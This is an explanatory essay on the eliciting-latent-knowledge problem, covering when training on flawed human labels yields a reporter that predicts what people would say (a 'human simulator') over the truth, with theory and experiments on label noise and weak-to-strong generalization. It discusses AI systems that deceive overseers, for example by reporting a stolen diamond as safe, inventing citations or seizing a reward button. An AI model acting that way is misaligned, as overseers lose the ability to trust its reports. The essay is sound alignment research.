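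If the loss counts disagreements with the labels, the best strategy is to give the most probable label in each case. *A Brief Introduction to Machine Learning for Engineers* (2017) explains that the minimum probability of error then replaces the entropy as the lowest achievable loss. The truthful reporter disagrees with 1% of the labels in all three examples. A reporter that can predict every mistake disagrees with none, so its advantage is one percentage point. With the dim videos, a reporter that knows the whole case still gets half of that 2% wrong, so it also disagrees with 1% of the labels and has no advantage. The advantage is also zero when the errors are random.

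The table shows how much higher the truthful reporter's loss is than the best possible reporter's. The log-loss figures are in bits per label. The squared error for each answer is the square of the difference between the stated probability and the label, with "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0.

| False labels (1% of the total) | Log loss, truthful reporter 99% sure | Log loss, truthful reporter 99.99% sure | Squared error, truthful reporter 99% sure | Wrong answers counted |
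|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully predictable | 0.081 | 0.133 | 0.0099 | 1 percentage point |
| Half the labels in an identifiable 2% of cases | 0.061 | 0.113 | 0.0049 | 0 |
| Random | 0 | 0.052 | 0 | 0 |

Menon and colleagues prove that if people are wrong less than half the time in every kind of case, the same yes-or-no answers are optimal for the labels and for the truth, which explains the zeros in the last column. A human simulator therefore has an advantage only in cases that usually fool people, such as glass copies. If these made up 1.25% of all cases and fooled people 80% of the time, the advantage would be 0.75 percentage points.

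Under log loss, the human simulator can gain an advantage by adjusting its confidence, without ever favouring a false answer. Suppose that people get 40% of dim videos wrong, and that these videos make up 2.5% of cases, so that 1% of all labels are still false. The human simulator then has an advantage of about 0.057 bits per label because it assigns the true answer a probability of 60% in dim videos. Rounding its answers to the more probable option would give the truth every time.

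The owner of a diamond, however, might reject any plan with more than a 10% chance of theft, rather than round at 50%. Menon and colleagues show that noise of this type preserves only the 50% threshold. If the predictor gives a plan a 10% chance of theft, and people misjudge that type of video 20% of the time in either direction, they will report a theft with a probability of 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, or 26%. A reporter that predicts their labels will therefore output 26%. To apply her 10% rule, the owner would have to know how often people misjudge that type of video.

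The guarantee also weakens as the error rate approaches one half. In another result, Menon and colleagues consider a reporter that falls slightly short of the best possible match with the labels, and bound how far it can fall short of the best possible accuracy on the truth. With a maximum error rate of 45%, the shortfall in accuracy can be up to ten times the shortfall in matching the labels. A reporter a tenth of a percentage point below the best match could therefore be a full percentage point below the best accuracy.

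Mathematics alone doesn't determine which loss correctly measures the advantage. In *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information*, Jiao, Courtade and colleagues (2014) require that processing the data without losing anything relevant should not increase the measured benefit of extra information. When there are three or more possible labels, only mutual information meets this requirement, up to a constant factor, and it corresponds to log loss. For yes-or-no labels, they find a family of acceptable measures, including those based on squared error and on counting wrong answers. The loss that matters for a reporter is the one its training lowers, which is commonly log loss.

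### When answers differ only in wording

A human simulator can gain a much larger advantage than any of these by predicting people's wording. Suppose that people who see a safe diamond write "yes" half the time and "it's still there" the other half, depending on whether the previous video showed a theft. A reporter that uses only the fact that the diamond is safe has to give each wording a probability of 50%, so its loss is one bit per label. A reporter that also uses the previous video has no loss. This one-bit advantage is about 12 times the advantage from fully predictable errors in 1% of labels. If people chose the wording at random, there would be no advantage.

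This kind of advantage is less worrying than you would think from the number, because a reporter can learn which words people use and still tell the truth with them. It would then fit these labels as well as a human simulator does. But it would have to learn something about how people answer, which could also help it predict their mistakes.

Christiano and colleagues suggest a less strict loss that doesn't depend on wording. The trainers compare each answer with an alternative, and the loss is 1 if the answer is unambiguously worse and 0 otherwise. "Yes" and "it's still there" would both get a loss of 0. A true answer would still get a loss of 1 if the labeller confidently believed something false. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that the rule also works badly for stated probabilities. If the diamond stays in the room, it isn't clear that an answer of 10% is unambiguously worse than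 one of 90%. They think trainers could get around this, for example by drawing many answers from the model to estimate its probabilities.

### How the advantage adds up

The small advantage per label adds up over the training set. With fully predictable errors in 1% of labels, the total is about 808 bits for 10,000 labels and about 80,800 bits for a million. In the dim-video example, the totals are about 608 and 60,800 bits. An advantage of 808 bits means that the human simulator assigned the actual labels a probability 2⁸⁰⁸ times as high as the truthful reporter did, a factor with more than 240 digits.

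At this error rate, each false label adds about 8 bits to the truthful reporter's loss. About 6.6 bits come from the false label itself and 1.4 from hedging on the 99 correct labels that go with it. When errors are rarer, the truthful reporter can be more confident, so each error adds more loss. With one false label in 1,000, each adds about 11.4 bits, or about 11,400 bits in total over a million labels. Making a tenth as many mistakes thus reduces the advantage of predicting human answers to about a seventh. At one error in a billion, the rate that Christiano and colleagues consider potentially achievable, a billion labels would give an expected advantage of about 31 bits, even if the error were predictable.

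Adding easy cases with correct labels increases the total advantage of the AI that predicts human answers. Suppose the trainers have 10,000 labels, of which 100 are false in a fully predictable way, and add 990,000 labels without any mistakes. The average advantage falls from 0.081 to about 0.0015 bits per label. But the truthful reporter now fits the labels best by being 99.99% sure, so its loss on each of the 100 false labels is higher than before, and the total advantage rises from 808 to about 1,473 bits. If training favours the truthful reporter by an amount that doesn't grow with the data, that amount has to exceed the total advantage, so diluting the mistakes with easy cases does not help the truthful reporter.

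## When the advantage decides what training produces

The lower loss of the reporter that predicts human answers determines what training produces only if it outweighs the training method's inductive bias. If the method is only slightly biased towards the truthful reporter, a few predictable errors in the labels could be enough to make training produce the other one, while a strong bias could withstand many errors.

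### The margin of error

Christiano and colleagues use "margin of error" for the amount of label error a training method can tolerate while still producing the truthful reporter. If 10,000 labels are enough to train that reporter, they think trainers can clearly tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000. If trainers want a billion labels, Christiano and colleagues have in mind a rate of one in a billion.

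Both figures amount to about one error or fewer in the whole training set. At one error in 100,000, a set of 10,000 labels has about a 90% chance of containing none. Without errors, both kinds of AI fit the labels equally well, and the training method only has to choose between them. Labels this accurate are almost certainly good enough for a method with the right bias, but the figures don't show that two errors, or even 200, would produce a human simulator.

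Christiano and his co-authors think trainers would be in a very good position if the bias favoured the truthful reporter and only a tiny fraction of the data supported the simulator. How tiny that fraction has to be depends on how strong the bias is. We can compare the bias with the simulator's loss advantage only if both are in the same unit.

### Weighing the labels against complexity

Bits can serve as that unit. Suppose a colleague already has the predictor and all the videos, and we want to send her the labels in as few bits as possible. We first send a description of a reporter, and then whatever she needs to correct its predictions. With an ideal code, the corrections take as many bits as the reporter's total log loss. If K is the number of bits that specify the reporter and L is its total loss on the labels, the message has the length

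K + L.

The principle of minimum description length is to prefer the reporter with the smallest sum. On this model, training produces the human simulator instead of the truthful reporter if

L(truthful) − L(simulator) > K(simulator) − K(truthful).

The left side is the total loss advantage, and the right side is the extra complexity of the simulator. The same rule follows from probabilities if each additional bit of description makes a reporter half as likely before anyone has seen the labels. Each bit of loss the reporter saves then makes it twice as likely.

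In an invented example, the human simulator takes 5,000 more bits to specify than the truthful reporter and predicts every false label. The truthful reporter hedges by the right amount. The table shows how many label errors would give the two the same total number of bits.

| Labels | Errors at which the totals are equal | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | about 1,100 | 1 in 9 |
| 1 million | about 390 | 1 in 2,600 |
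| 1 billion | about 210 | 1 in 5 million |

With 100,000 times as many labels, the tolerable number of errors falls to about a fifth, but the tolerable rate falls by a factor of more than 500,000. This is why Christiano and colleagues expect the margin for error to grow when a method can learn from fewer examples. But the table overstates how many errors are tolerable, because it compares the truthful reporter with only one rival.

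### Isolated errors and errors with a pattern

Suppose exactly one of N labels is false. A truthful reporter that hedges by the right amount gives false labels a probability of 1/N, so the false label adds log₂ N bits to its loss. Hedging on the correct labels adds about 1.4 bits more, for a total of about log₂ N + 1.4, or 21.4 bits with a million labels.

Another reporter could avoid this loss by treating the one case as an exception. But its description must then identify that case among N, which takes about log₂ N bits, or 19.9 for a million. That leaves a saving of at most 1.4 bits, which the instruction to reverse the answer in that case will use up. A few cases, such as the first video in the set, have shorter descriptions, but most do not.

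The same is true of many scattered errors. If 100 of 10,000 labels are false and the errors have nothing in common, they add about 808 bits to the truthful reporter's loss, while a list of the 100 cases takes about 803 bits.

A mistake with a compact pattern is different, because the reporter has to describe the pattern only once. Suppose the rule "answer yes for glass copies" takes 200 bits. A rule this short is plausible only because the predictor already tracks how glass scatters light, so the rule can refer to that instead of describing glass from scratch. In a million labels with no other mistakes, the truthful reporter needs about 197 extra bits to account for 11 mislabelled glass copies, 213 for 12, and 11,400 for 1,000. The rule therefore takes fewer bits once there are at least 12 mislabelled copies.

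So a dozen errors of one kind can be enough for another reporter to beat the truthful one, whereas the limit in the table above was 390. That other reporter is truthful with one exception, so it is not a human simulator.

### Patches against a full simulation

A patched reporter whose exceptions cover every predictable mistake has the same loss as the human simulator. So the argument from label errors doesn't show that a full human simulator will beat a patched reporter.

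Which of them has the smaller total depends on how many kinds of mistake people make. In this example, each patch takes 200 bits, the simulator again takes 5,000 bits more than the truthful reporter, and each kind of mistake adds 1,000 bits to the loss of any reporter that doesn't predict it. The table gives each reporter's total, excluding the bits common to all three.

| Kinds of mistake | Truthful reporter | Patched reporter | Human simulator |
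|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 200 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 5,000 | 1,000 | 5,000 |
| 10 | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| 25 | 25,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| 40 | 40,000 | 8,000 | 5,000 |

The patched reporter beats the truthful one from the first kind of mistake. The human simulator beats the truthful reporter only after the fifth kind, and it beats the patched reporter only when there are more than 25, because describing the person once is then simpler than listing all her kinds of mistakes.

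Rare mistakes bring that point closer. If a kind of mistake adds only 50 bits to the loss, leaving it unpatched adds less to the reporter's total than a 200-bit patch would. The simulator predicts the mistake without any extra bits. Ten common kinds at 200 bits each and 60 rare ones at 50 bits each also come to 5,000. In general, a patched reporter's total is the sum, over all kinds of mistake, of the patch or the loss, whichever is smaller. People probably make a great many rare mistakes, which favours the simulator if the training set is large enough to include them.

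The difference between a patched reporter and a human simulator matters most in new cases. Suppose the vault's AI finds a plan that removes the diamond with a trick unlike anything in the training data, and the video looks normal. The patched reporter has no patch for this trick, so it reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is still there. If label errors produce a patched reporter, they do limited damage, because its false answers stay close to the kinds of cases that people mislabelled.

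A reporter that is wrong in only a few kinds of cases can still be enough to lose the diamond. The AI searches a huge number of plans for one with a good-looking video and a reassuring answer from the reporter, and a plan to swap the diamond for a glass copy has both. If the reporter is wrong about even one kind of case, a strong search may find a plan that exploits the error.

It is also unclear how far a patch will extend. The labels for glass copies fit the rule "say yes to glass copies", but they also fit "say yes to copies of any material" and "say yes to anything that looks like a diamond on camera". If people in the training set never missed a theft that was visible on video, the labels don't rule out the broadest rule. That rule would give the same answers about the diamond as a human simulator, and it may take far fewer than 5,000 bits because it doesn't need a model of a person.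 Inductive bias, which was supposed to decide between the truthful reporter and the simulator, therefore also decides how many of the reporter's answers stay truthful after a patch.

### When the simulator is simpler from the start

So far the truthful reporter has been simpler than the simulator. Christiano and colleagues worry most about the opposite case, which arises when the predictor's concepts are very far from human ones. The simulator then has the smaller total even with perfect labels, so more accurate labels cannot create a margin of error.

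In 2021 Christiano illustrated this with invented numbers. The predictor's model of the world takes a trillion bits. Translating it into human language takes another 10,000, but predicting what a human will answer takes only 1,000, because the model already contains people and the reporter only has to refer to them. The simulator is therefore 9,000 bits shorter than the truthful reporter, and every patch to the truthful reporter would widen the gap.

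Christiano and colleagues considered training a separate reporter for each type of question and found that this fails for a large enough predictor. To answer questions about diamonds alone, the truthful reporter needs to translate only a few concepts, while a simulator still needs most of its model of a person. But there is no obvious upper bound on how complicated the translation of even one concept could become. Preventing the reporter from reusing the predictor's knowledge of people would not be enough either, because a reporter that models people on its own could still be simpler than the truthful one. Christiano and colleagues add that a complex translation may require a lot of training data, and more data lowers the tolerable error rate.

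Christiano also proposed a way to close the 9,000-bit gap. Training would first specify the translation and the part that predicts human answers, which takes 11,000 bits. It would then fill in the model of people, accepting only models whose answers agree with the translation on a set of correctly labelled cases. If only one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible models of people uses language correctly, this condition supplies 10,000 bits of the information needed to specify the right one. The truthful reporter then needs a net 1,000 bits, the same as the simulator.

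Christiano himself says this can at best remove the simulator's head start. A follow-up, *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*, describes the same scheme as a model of the world with a "human-sized hole" for training to fill. It identifies many problems with the scheme and offers solutions to some.

### How gradient descent differs from counting bits

Gradient descent starts with one network and changes it in small steps, so the result depends on the initial network and what it learns first, as well as on total description length. Comparing description lengths alone treats training as if it picked the finished reporter with the smallest total.

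Each training step follows the average over many labels, so a change that helps with most cases usually comes before one that helps with a few. A network might therefore learn to report the truth about the diamond first and learn the exception for glass copies later. If trainers stop in between, they keep the truthful reporter, even though the one with the exception has the smaller total. Early stopping is one of the complexity penalties that Christiano and colleagues mention.

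One participant in an online discussion of label errors thought early stopping could probably keep a more capable model from doing worse than a less capable one trained on the same labels. But this would depend on how quickly models learn the task and how quickly they learn the labellers' errors, and the trainers might have to stop so early that performance levels off. Early stopping also offers little protection against a reporter that relies on the video from the start, because nothing delays a reporter that fits the ordinary cases as well as the truthful one does.

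Weight decay, another common penalty, discourages large values among the network's internal numbers rather than long descriptions. Training programs commonly average the loss over the labels and add a penalty of fixed strength. The advantage per label then matters rather than the total, so diluting the mistakes with easy cases does help. In the earlier example, adding 990,000 labels without mistakes raised the total advantage but lowered the advantage per label from 0.081 to 0.0015 bits. A penalty that favours the truthful reporter by the equivalent of 0.01 bits per label would be too weak before these labels were added and strong enough afterwards.

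Counting bits also overstates the disadvantage of memorising scattered errors, because a large network can store them in capacity that would otherwise go unused.

Finally, a network needs only a small change to use something it has already learned, however many bits that would take to write out. If the predictor already represents what people in the scene believe, a few steps of training may connect the reporter to that representation. The same is true if the predictor clearly represents where the diamond is. What the predictor has already learned can therefore favour either reporter, and people who study language models disagree about which one it favours in practice.

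### Reasoning with human judgement or about it

Zack M. Davis, who writes about AI alignment, and John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, debated this in the comments on Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*. In the dialogue, the pessimist Doomimir makes the argument from human error. The hopeful Simplicia finds it plausible as philosophy but wonders how it fits with evidence that neural networks tolerate a great deal of label noise. She suggests that both outcomes may be possible for different kinds of systems. Doomimir is interrupted before he can present his evidence.

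In the comments, Wentworth took over the part of Doomimir, while Davis kept writing as Simplicia. Wentworth said he was speaking for the character and would not necessarily say all of it himself.

Davis started from "Two Kinds of Generalization", a 2015 post in which Christiano compares two systems that label videos. One is a human classifier, which predicts the label a person would choose. The other finds the label using a model of how descriptions correspond to videos, roughly like the one in a human brain. They differ on a video that consists of a written offer of $100 for labelling it an apple. The human classifier may answer "apple", because a person might take the money.

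In Davis's terms, the human classifier reasons about the labeller, while the other system reasons with a model like the labeller's own. According to Christiano, a search for simple Turing machines would tend to find the human classifier, while a search for small circuits would tend to find the other system. A simple Turing machine is a short program with no limit on its running time, whereas a circuit needs physical parts for every step. Counting bits of description is like searching for short programs, so it may overstate the human classifier's chances in a network that has to answer in a fixed number of steps.

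Davis agreed that a search through all possible programs for the one that gets the most reward would find one whose only goal is to seize the reward button. But trainers don't search that way. Language models get most of their abilities from predicting text, and training on human ratings then adjusts them slightly, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, could list bribing the labeller as a way to get good ratings, but Davis thought this was because such reasoning appears on the internet, not because the model was trying to maximise its own ratings. Davis expected these models, to some extent, to tell raters what they want to hear, but doubted this would be fatal.

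Wentworth replied that people understand the bribe at once, so any system with a similar preference for simple explanations should too. A system that could not would be much worse than people in an important respect. A model also doesn't need a complete theory of its raters to exploit them, since it can learn to predict their errors one by one. Learning from internet text should make this easier, because it contains so much information about how people judge things. According to another comment in the thread, the penalty for moving away from the original model mainly applies to output that the original model would almost never have produced, but threats and promises are common on the internet.

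Davis asked why, in that case, language models don't threaten or bribe their raters. Wentworth answered that these are poor ways to get high ratings from people who know the AI can neither hurt nor pay them. Tricks work better and are harder to notice. Raters may share a popular false belief and reward the model for repeating it, even if the model has learned the truth from expert papers. They may also like detailed citations they have no time to check, and so teach the model to invent them.

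These examples are better evidence for patches than for a full simulation. "Add detailed citations" is a short rule that training rewards in many cases, and a model can follow it without representing a rater. Wentworth describes how a patched reporter would come about, by learning errors one by one. His argument doesn't depend on models reasoning about their raters in Davis's sense, so Davis's doubt that they do is no reason to expect the truthful reporter. Davis's argument about the consequences is stronger, because a model with a limited set of bad habits is less dangerous than one that says whatever a person would believe.

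They also disagreed about what would count as evidence. Davis cited a 2020 experiment by Stiennon and colleagues on summarising text. Human raters liked the summaries better when training moved the model a little way from its starting point, but less when it moved far. Wentworth objected that the experiment still judged the summaries by human ratings, so it could not detect cases in which the ratings were wrong. Researchers need a better source of truth than the training labels to find those cases. Another participant thought the claim that learning from internet text makes raters easier to exploit was meaningless without numbers, because the effect would have to be large enough to outweigh the observation that current systems mostly work.

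## What experiments show about copying labellers' mistakes

To compare faulty labels with correct answers, some researchers have corrected old datasets, while others have planted errors in the labels and observed what a model learned. The results bear on two premises of the argument: that people's mistakes are partly predictable, and that training favours a model that predicts them.

### How predictable people's mistakes are

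People's errors cluster in certain cases, whereas random errors would be spread evenly. In *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited* (2021), workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, relabelled the photographs in two standard collections. Their errors depended on the individual picture, not just on its category. In *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets* (2023), 32 people labelled overhead images of the Earth's surface. Some images and categories had more errors than others.

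A reporter that can identify hard pictures can't necessarily predict when people will get them wrong, so these errors may be only partly predictable, like those in the dim videos.

Information about who produced the data can also help a model. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) trained the language model BERT on three datasets written by crowdworkers, once on the plain examples and once with a code identifying the writer added to each example.

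| Dataset | Accuracy without the code | Accuracy with the code |
|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science questions) | 52.2% | 56.4% |
| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 53.6% | 55.3% |
| MNLI (how two sentences relate) | 82.9% | 84.5% |

The difference for CommonsenseQA could have been due to chance. Even without a code identifying the writer, a model can sometimes tell who wrote an example from its text. When Geva and colleagues trained BERT to recognise the five most productive writers from their examples, it did well on CommonsenseQA and poorly on MNLI. They also tested models on writers who had contributed nothing to the training set, and accuracy on OpenBookQA fell by up to 23 percentage points. In the two smaller datasets, the main problem was unfamiliarity with a writer's habits rather than harder questions, since moving a few of a productive writer's examples into the training set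 raised accuracy on the rest by 10 to 20 points.

These crowdworkers wrote the questions as well as the answers, and the experiment shows that their habits are predictable but doesn't show that their errors are. It suggests that a model may be able to infer a labeller's identity even when it is hidden. A labeller who only clicks "yes" or "no" after watching a video gives the model much less information to identify them by.

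The AI's own answers can also lead labellers to make predictable mistakes. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 two-choice questions about law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. For each question, the participants saw an answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions, and the participants knew that it was usually but not always right.

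Participants were more confident in GPT-4's answer after their research than before it, even when the answer was wrong, although their confidence rose less in those cases. The same happened in a second wave of participants, who could earn $15 for each correct answer. On average, participants got 73% to 74% right, about the same as GPT-4 alone and as a separate group of ten people who researched without AI.

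Individual scores varied much less among people who saw GPT-4's answers, with a standard deviation of 4 to 6 percentage points, against 12 in the group of ten. We would expect this if most people ended up agreeing with the AI. Their mistakes would then fall on the questions it got wrong, even though their average accuracy was no lower.

In an earlier experiment, 192 people could question GPT-3.5, and the average probability they gave to the model's answer rose from 53% to 81% over the conversation. Reading arguments for both answers beforehand made people more accurate when the model was wrong, but not overall. In the version published in 2026, Recchia and colleagues caution that the lack of an overall benefit applies only to the simple forms of help they tested.

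A reporter could learn from labels like these that people tend to accept what the AI has told them, which is a very short rule. But GPT-4's wrong answers may have been its best guesses. If so, a truthful reporter would make the same mistakes as the labellers and would not be penalised, as with Christiano's hidden chair. Such labels favour a human simulator only when the AI has information showing that the answer people saw was wrong, and Recchia and colleagues did not test whether GPT-4 had such information.

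### Correcting the labels in test sets

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, looked for wrong labels in ten widely used datasets, mainly in the test sets, which developers keep out of training to measure accuracy on new cases. Software flagged labels that conflicted with a trained model's predictions. Mechanical Turk workers then checked flagged examples, five workers per example, and on average confirmed about half as errors. Northcutt and colleagues estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average, ranging from 0.15% for handwritten digits to about 10% for quick drawings.

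In ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, the workers confirmed errors in about 6% of the labels. Experts then examined a sample of the images that the software had not flagged and found problems with 16% of them, which would bring the total to nearly 20%. But in more than half of these additional cases, two labels fit the picture, so the original label wasn't exactly false.

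Correcting the labels hardly changed how 34 existing models ranked on the ImageNet test images as a whole, but it largely reversed their ranking on the 1,428 images that had a wrong label and a clear correction. On those images, NASNet, a large network, fell from first place to 29th, while ResNet-18, a much smaller network, rose from last place to first.

None of the models had trained on these images, so they could not have memorised the false labels. Northcutt and colleagues suggest that large networks learn patterns of human error that small ones lack the capacity to learn. They leave other explanations open. For example, developers may have tuned the newer and larger networks until they did well on this test set.

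The way Northcutt and colleagues selected the images may also have contributed to the reversal. Their software used the network ResNet-50 to flag suspicious ImageNet labels, and a correction counted as clear only if workers preferred the label suggested by this network's predictions. ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, which share a design, then took the top two places on the corrected labels, perhaps partly because of their similarity to the network used to pick the images. Northcutt and colleagues saw the same trend among 13 models on another dataset, but only 18 images there had a clear correction.

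### Why random errors do so little harm

Neural networks have a reputation for coping well with wrong labels, which was one of the hopeful points in Davis's dialogue. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks to recognise handwritten digits using data with up to 100 randomly labelled images for every correctly labelled one. Their best network still recognised more than 90% of new digits.

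At that level, out of every 101 labels on images of a seven, about 11 are "seven" and about 10 are each of the other nine digits. With enough data, the random errors roughly cancel, leaving the small surplus of correct labels. Noisier labels require more data. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed 2,000 correct labels when there were ten random labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were fifty.

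Rolnick and colleagues also tested structured errors. They added 20 noisy labels for each correct one and made some wrong digits more common than others, such as those that networks most easily confuse with the right digit. Accuracy stayed close to what it was with purely random errors until the most common wrong digit was almost as frequent as the right digit.

But even in the structured version, the chance of a particular wrong label depended only on the true digit, not on the individual image. With this class-conditional noise, the networks had nothing to gain by learning when labels were wrong, so the results aren't evidence against the argument from predictable errors. A better test would be to label every slanted seven as a one and every upright seven correctly.

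Priebe, Huang and colleagues later proved a result of this kind in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise* (2022). If labels are wrong at random and each wrong category is equally likely, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as the data grow. With K categories, this holds when fewer than (K − 1)/K of the labels are wrong. For ten digits the limit is 90%, and in the hardest test by Rolnick and colleagues about 89% of the labels were wrong. For yes-or-no questions the limit is 50%, the same as in the theorem by Menon and colleagues.

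Human errors depend on the image, but that doesn't always make them more harmful on average. In *Human-annotated label noise and their impact on ConvNets*, a study of images taken from above, human errors affected two networks less than artificial errors that depended only on the category. Average accuracy can stay high, though, even if a network copies people's mistakes on the few kinds of image they usually mislabel.

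### Learning from a weaker model

An experiment closer to the vault example needs a labeller who knows less than the model being trained, and correct answers to check the results against. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) met both requirements in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* by using a small language model in place of the human labeller. Their models were related to GPT-4, and the largest took about ten million times as much computation to train as the smallest.

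They first trained a small model on correct labels for some task, which made it a mediocre supervisor. The supervisor then labelled new examples, and a larger model, the student, trained on those labels. Burns and colleagues also trained the larger model on correct labels, and used its accuracy as a ceiling. They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) / (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

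The PGR is 0.5 if the supervisor's accuracy is 60%, the student's is 75% and the ceiling is 90%. It is 0 if the student is only as accurate as its supervisor, and 1 if the student reaches the ceiling.

| Task | Performance gap recovered |
|---|---|
| 22 sets of yes-or-no questions about language | More than 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students |
| Chess puzzles | Close to 0 with the weakest supervisors, but sometimes above 0.4 when supervisor and student were close in size |
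| Predicting which chatbot reply people prefer | Usually about 0.1 and almost never above 0.2 |

Students nearly always became more accurate than their supervisors, so training did not simply produce the model that best imitated the labels. Burns and colleagues point out that with unlimited data and no other influence, a student trained to fit the labels would imitate them perfectly and be no more accurate than its supervisor (a PGR of zero).

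The students did copy some mistakes. In many cases, a student agreed with its supervisor more often than the supervisor was right. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, both must give the same wrong answer in at least 10% of cases. Some of these shared errors may occur because the questions are hard for both models, not because the student copied its supervisor.

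Changes during training are better evidence of copying. When the student was much larger than the supervisor, its true accuracy often rose and then fell before it had gone through the training data once. This supports the idea that a network can learn the truth first and the labellers' errors later. On the language tasks, stopping when true accuracy peaked would have raised the PGR by about 15 percentage points, but Burns and colleagues needed the correct answers to find that peak. When they instead stopped where the student best matched the supervisor's labels, they got only about a third of the improvement. Stronger weight decay made no significant difference.

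Larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller students did. Burns and colleagues suggest that a large pretrained model may have difficulty fitting the errors of a smaller one, at least with limited data. Northcutt and colleagues found the opposite in networks trained on human labels, where larger networks copied more of the errors.

The researchers also tried a confidence loss, an extra term that reinforces the student's own predictions even where they contradict the labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, it raised the median PGR on the language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8, and the student copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes. The added term didn't help on every task, and it slightly lowered performance when the student was small.

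### Changing the errors without changing their number

The same study also tested whether the type of mistake matters when the error rate stays the same. In one experiment, the supervisor and student worked from the same list of numbers, a language model's internal representation of a science question. The supervisor used only the first part of the list and the student used all of it, so the student could reproduce every answer the supervisor gave. The student was little more accurate than the supervisor and copied many of its errors.

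Burns and colleagues then replaced these labels with correct ones and flipped some at random until the accuracy was the same as before. The student was much more accurate than these new labels. To combine both types of error, they also added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 of the numbers. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the random mistakes. The student had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones, as we would expect from the calculation of the loss advantage.

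Experiments on the ordinary language tasks used several sets of artificial labels, each with the same error rate as a real supervisor. The sets placed their errors on different questions: the longest, the shortest, those where the ceiling model was least confident, or those where it was confidently right. The performance gap recovered (PGR) varied widely between the sets. Students learned the errors on long questions especially fast, whereas students trained on labels with random errors often kept improving throughout training.

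Finally, Burns and colleagues made copying as easy as possible by adding to every question a sentence that stated the supervisor's label as an opinion and asked what the student thought. The average PGR fell from about 0.2 on the original tasks to 0.002. With the confidence loss, it fell from about 0.8 to 0.046, although several tasks still showed some improvement over the supervisor.

The rest of the question was unchanged, so the student had as much information about the right answer as before. But it could now predict all of the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes, by repeating the opinion in the question. Any tendency these models had to give the true answer recovered part of the gap when the supervisor's mistakes were hard to predict, but had almost no effect when the mistakes were obvious.

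A reporter trained on human labels would be somewhere in between. It would have to work out what a person thinks, but it might be very good at that. Burns and colleagues expect future models to predict people well because they train on so much human text, whereas the student models in their experiments had no comparable practice at predicting small language models. They also note that the students had probably seen many of the tasks in some form in their original training data, written by competent humans. Because of both differences, human supervision could work less well than their results suggest. They propose checking this by having young schoolchildren label data for a strong model.

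### Telling a patch from a simulation

A student can copy its supervisor's mistakes without simulating the supervisor. It might be a patched reporter, which tells the truth but has learned to reverse its answers on long questions. It might also repeat an opinion stated in the question without modelling the person who holds it. Either student would match the false labels, as a full simulation would.

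To tell a patch from a human simulator, researchers would have to test the model on a type of mistake that was absent from its training. They could, for example, train a reporter on mislabelled glass copies and then show it a theft behind a hacked camera. Even this might not be enough, because a broad patch could give the same answer as a human simulator. Burns and colleagues tested their student models on new questions of the same types as those used in training, where a patch and a simulator give the same answers.

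One of their experiments shows that a student can copy mistakes in its answers while its internal state holds more accurate information. They trained a simple classifier on correct labels to read the answer from a model's internal state. The classifier was right 72% of the time on average before the model had any training on the task, and 78% after the model had trained on a supervisor's faulty labels. The second figure was noticeably better than the student's own answers. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. So training on faulty labels made the truth easier to read from the student's internal state, even though the student's answers still reflected some of the supervisor's errors. The vault's owner faces the same gap between the information in the predictor and the reporter's answers.

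### Which errors a student inherits

In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), Wen, Qiu and colleagues had AI agents, all copies of Claude, search for better ways to train a strong model on a weak model's labels. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* gives the results for two small open models. Two human researchers had reached a PGR of 0.23 after working on the best earlier methods for seven days. The agents reached 0.97 after five more days. However, The Decoder's *Claude beat human researchers on an alignment task* reported that the gains disappeared in production.

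Calculating a PGR requires correct answers, so a search for methods with a high PGR relies on information that trainers would lack for questions they can't check. Most methods also still fall short of the ceiling. *Trust Functions* (2026), which proposes a way to decide which weak labels to trust, describes a persistent gap between students of weak supervisors and models trained on correct labels.

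Theoretical work has made more progress on the question of which errors a student takes over. Most of it concerns linear models, which predict a number by adding up features of the case with different weights. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, split a supervisor's error into a part that the student's features can express and a part that they can't. In the simplest version of their model, the student inherits all of the first part and none of the second. Its squared error is then

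student's error = error with correct labels + inherited part of the supervisor's error.

The student beats its supervisor only if it filters out an amount of the supervisor's error larger than the error it would make with correct labels. The supervisor's accuracy alone therefore doesn't determine the student's. Li and Cai give an example in which the supervisors' average squared error is 5 in two situations, but the student's is 3 in the first and 6 in the second. This would happen, for instance, if the student had an error of 2 with correct labels and inherited 1 of the supervisors' 5 in the first situation and 4 in the second.

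In this model, a student whose features describe how people misjudge videos can express those misjudgements and will copy them. A student that knew more about people would then be worse at filtering out human errors. This would fit the experiments by Burns and colleagues, in which the students may have copied few errors because they had poor features for predicting a small model. But a linear student is very different from a language model, and nobody has measured how well a language model's internal features express the mistakes of its human labellers.

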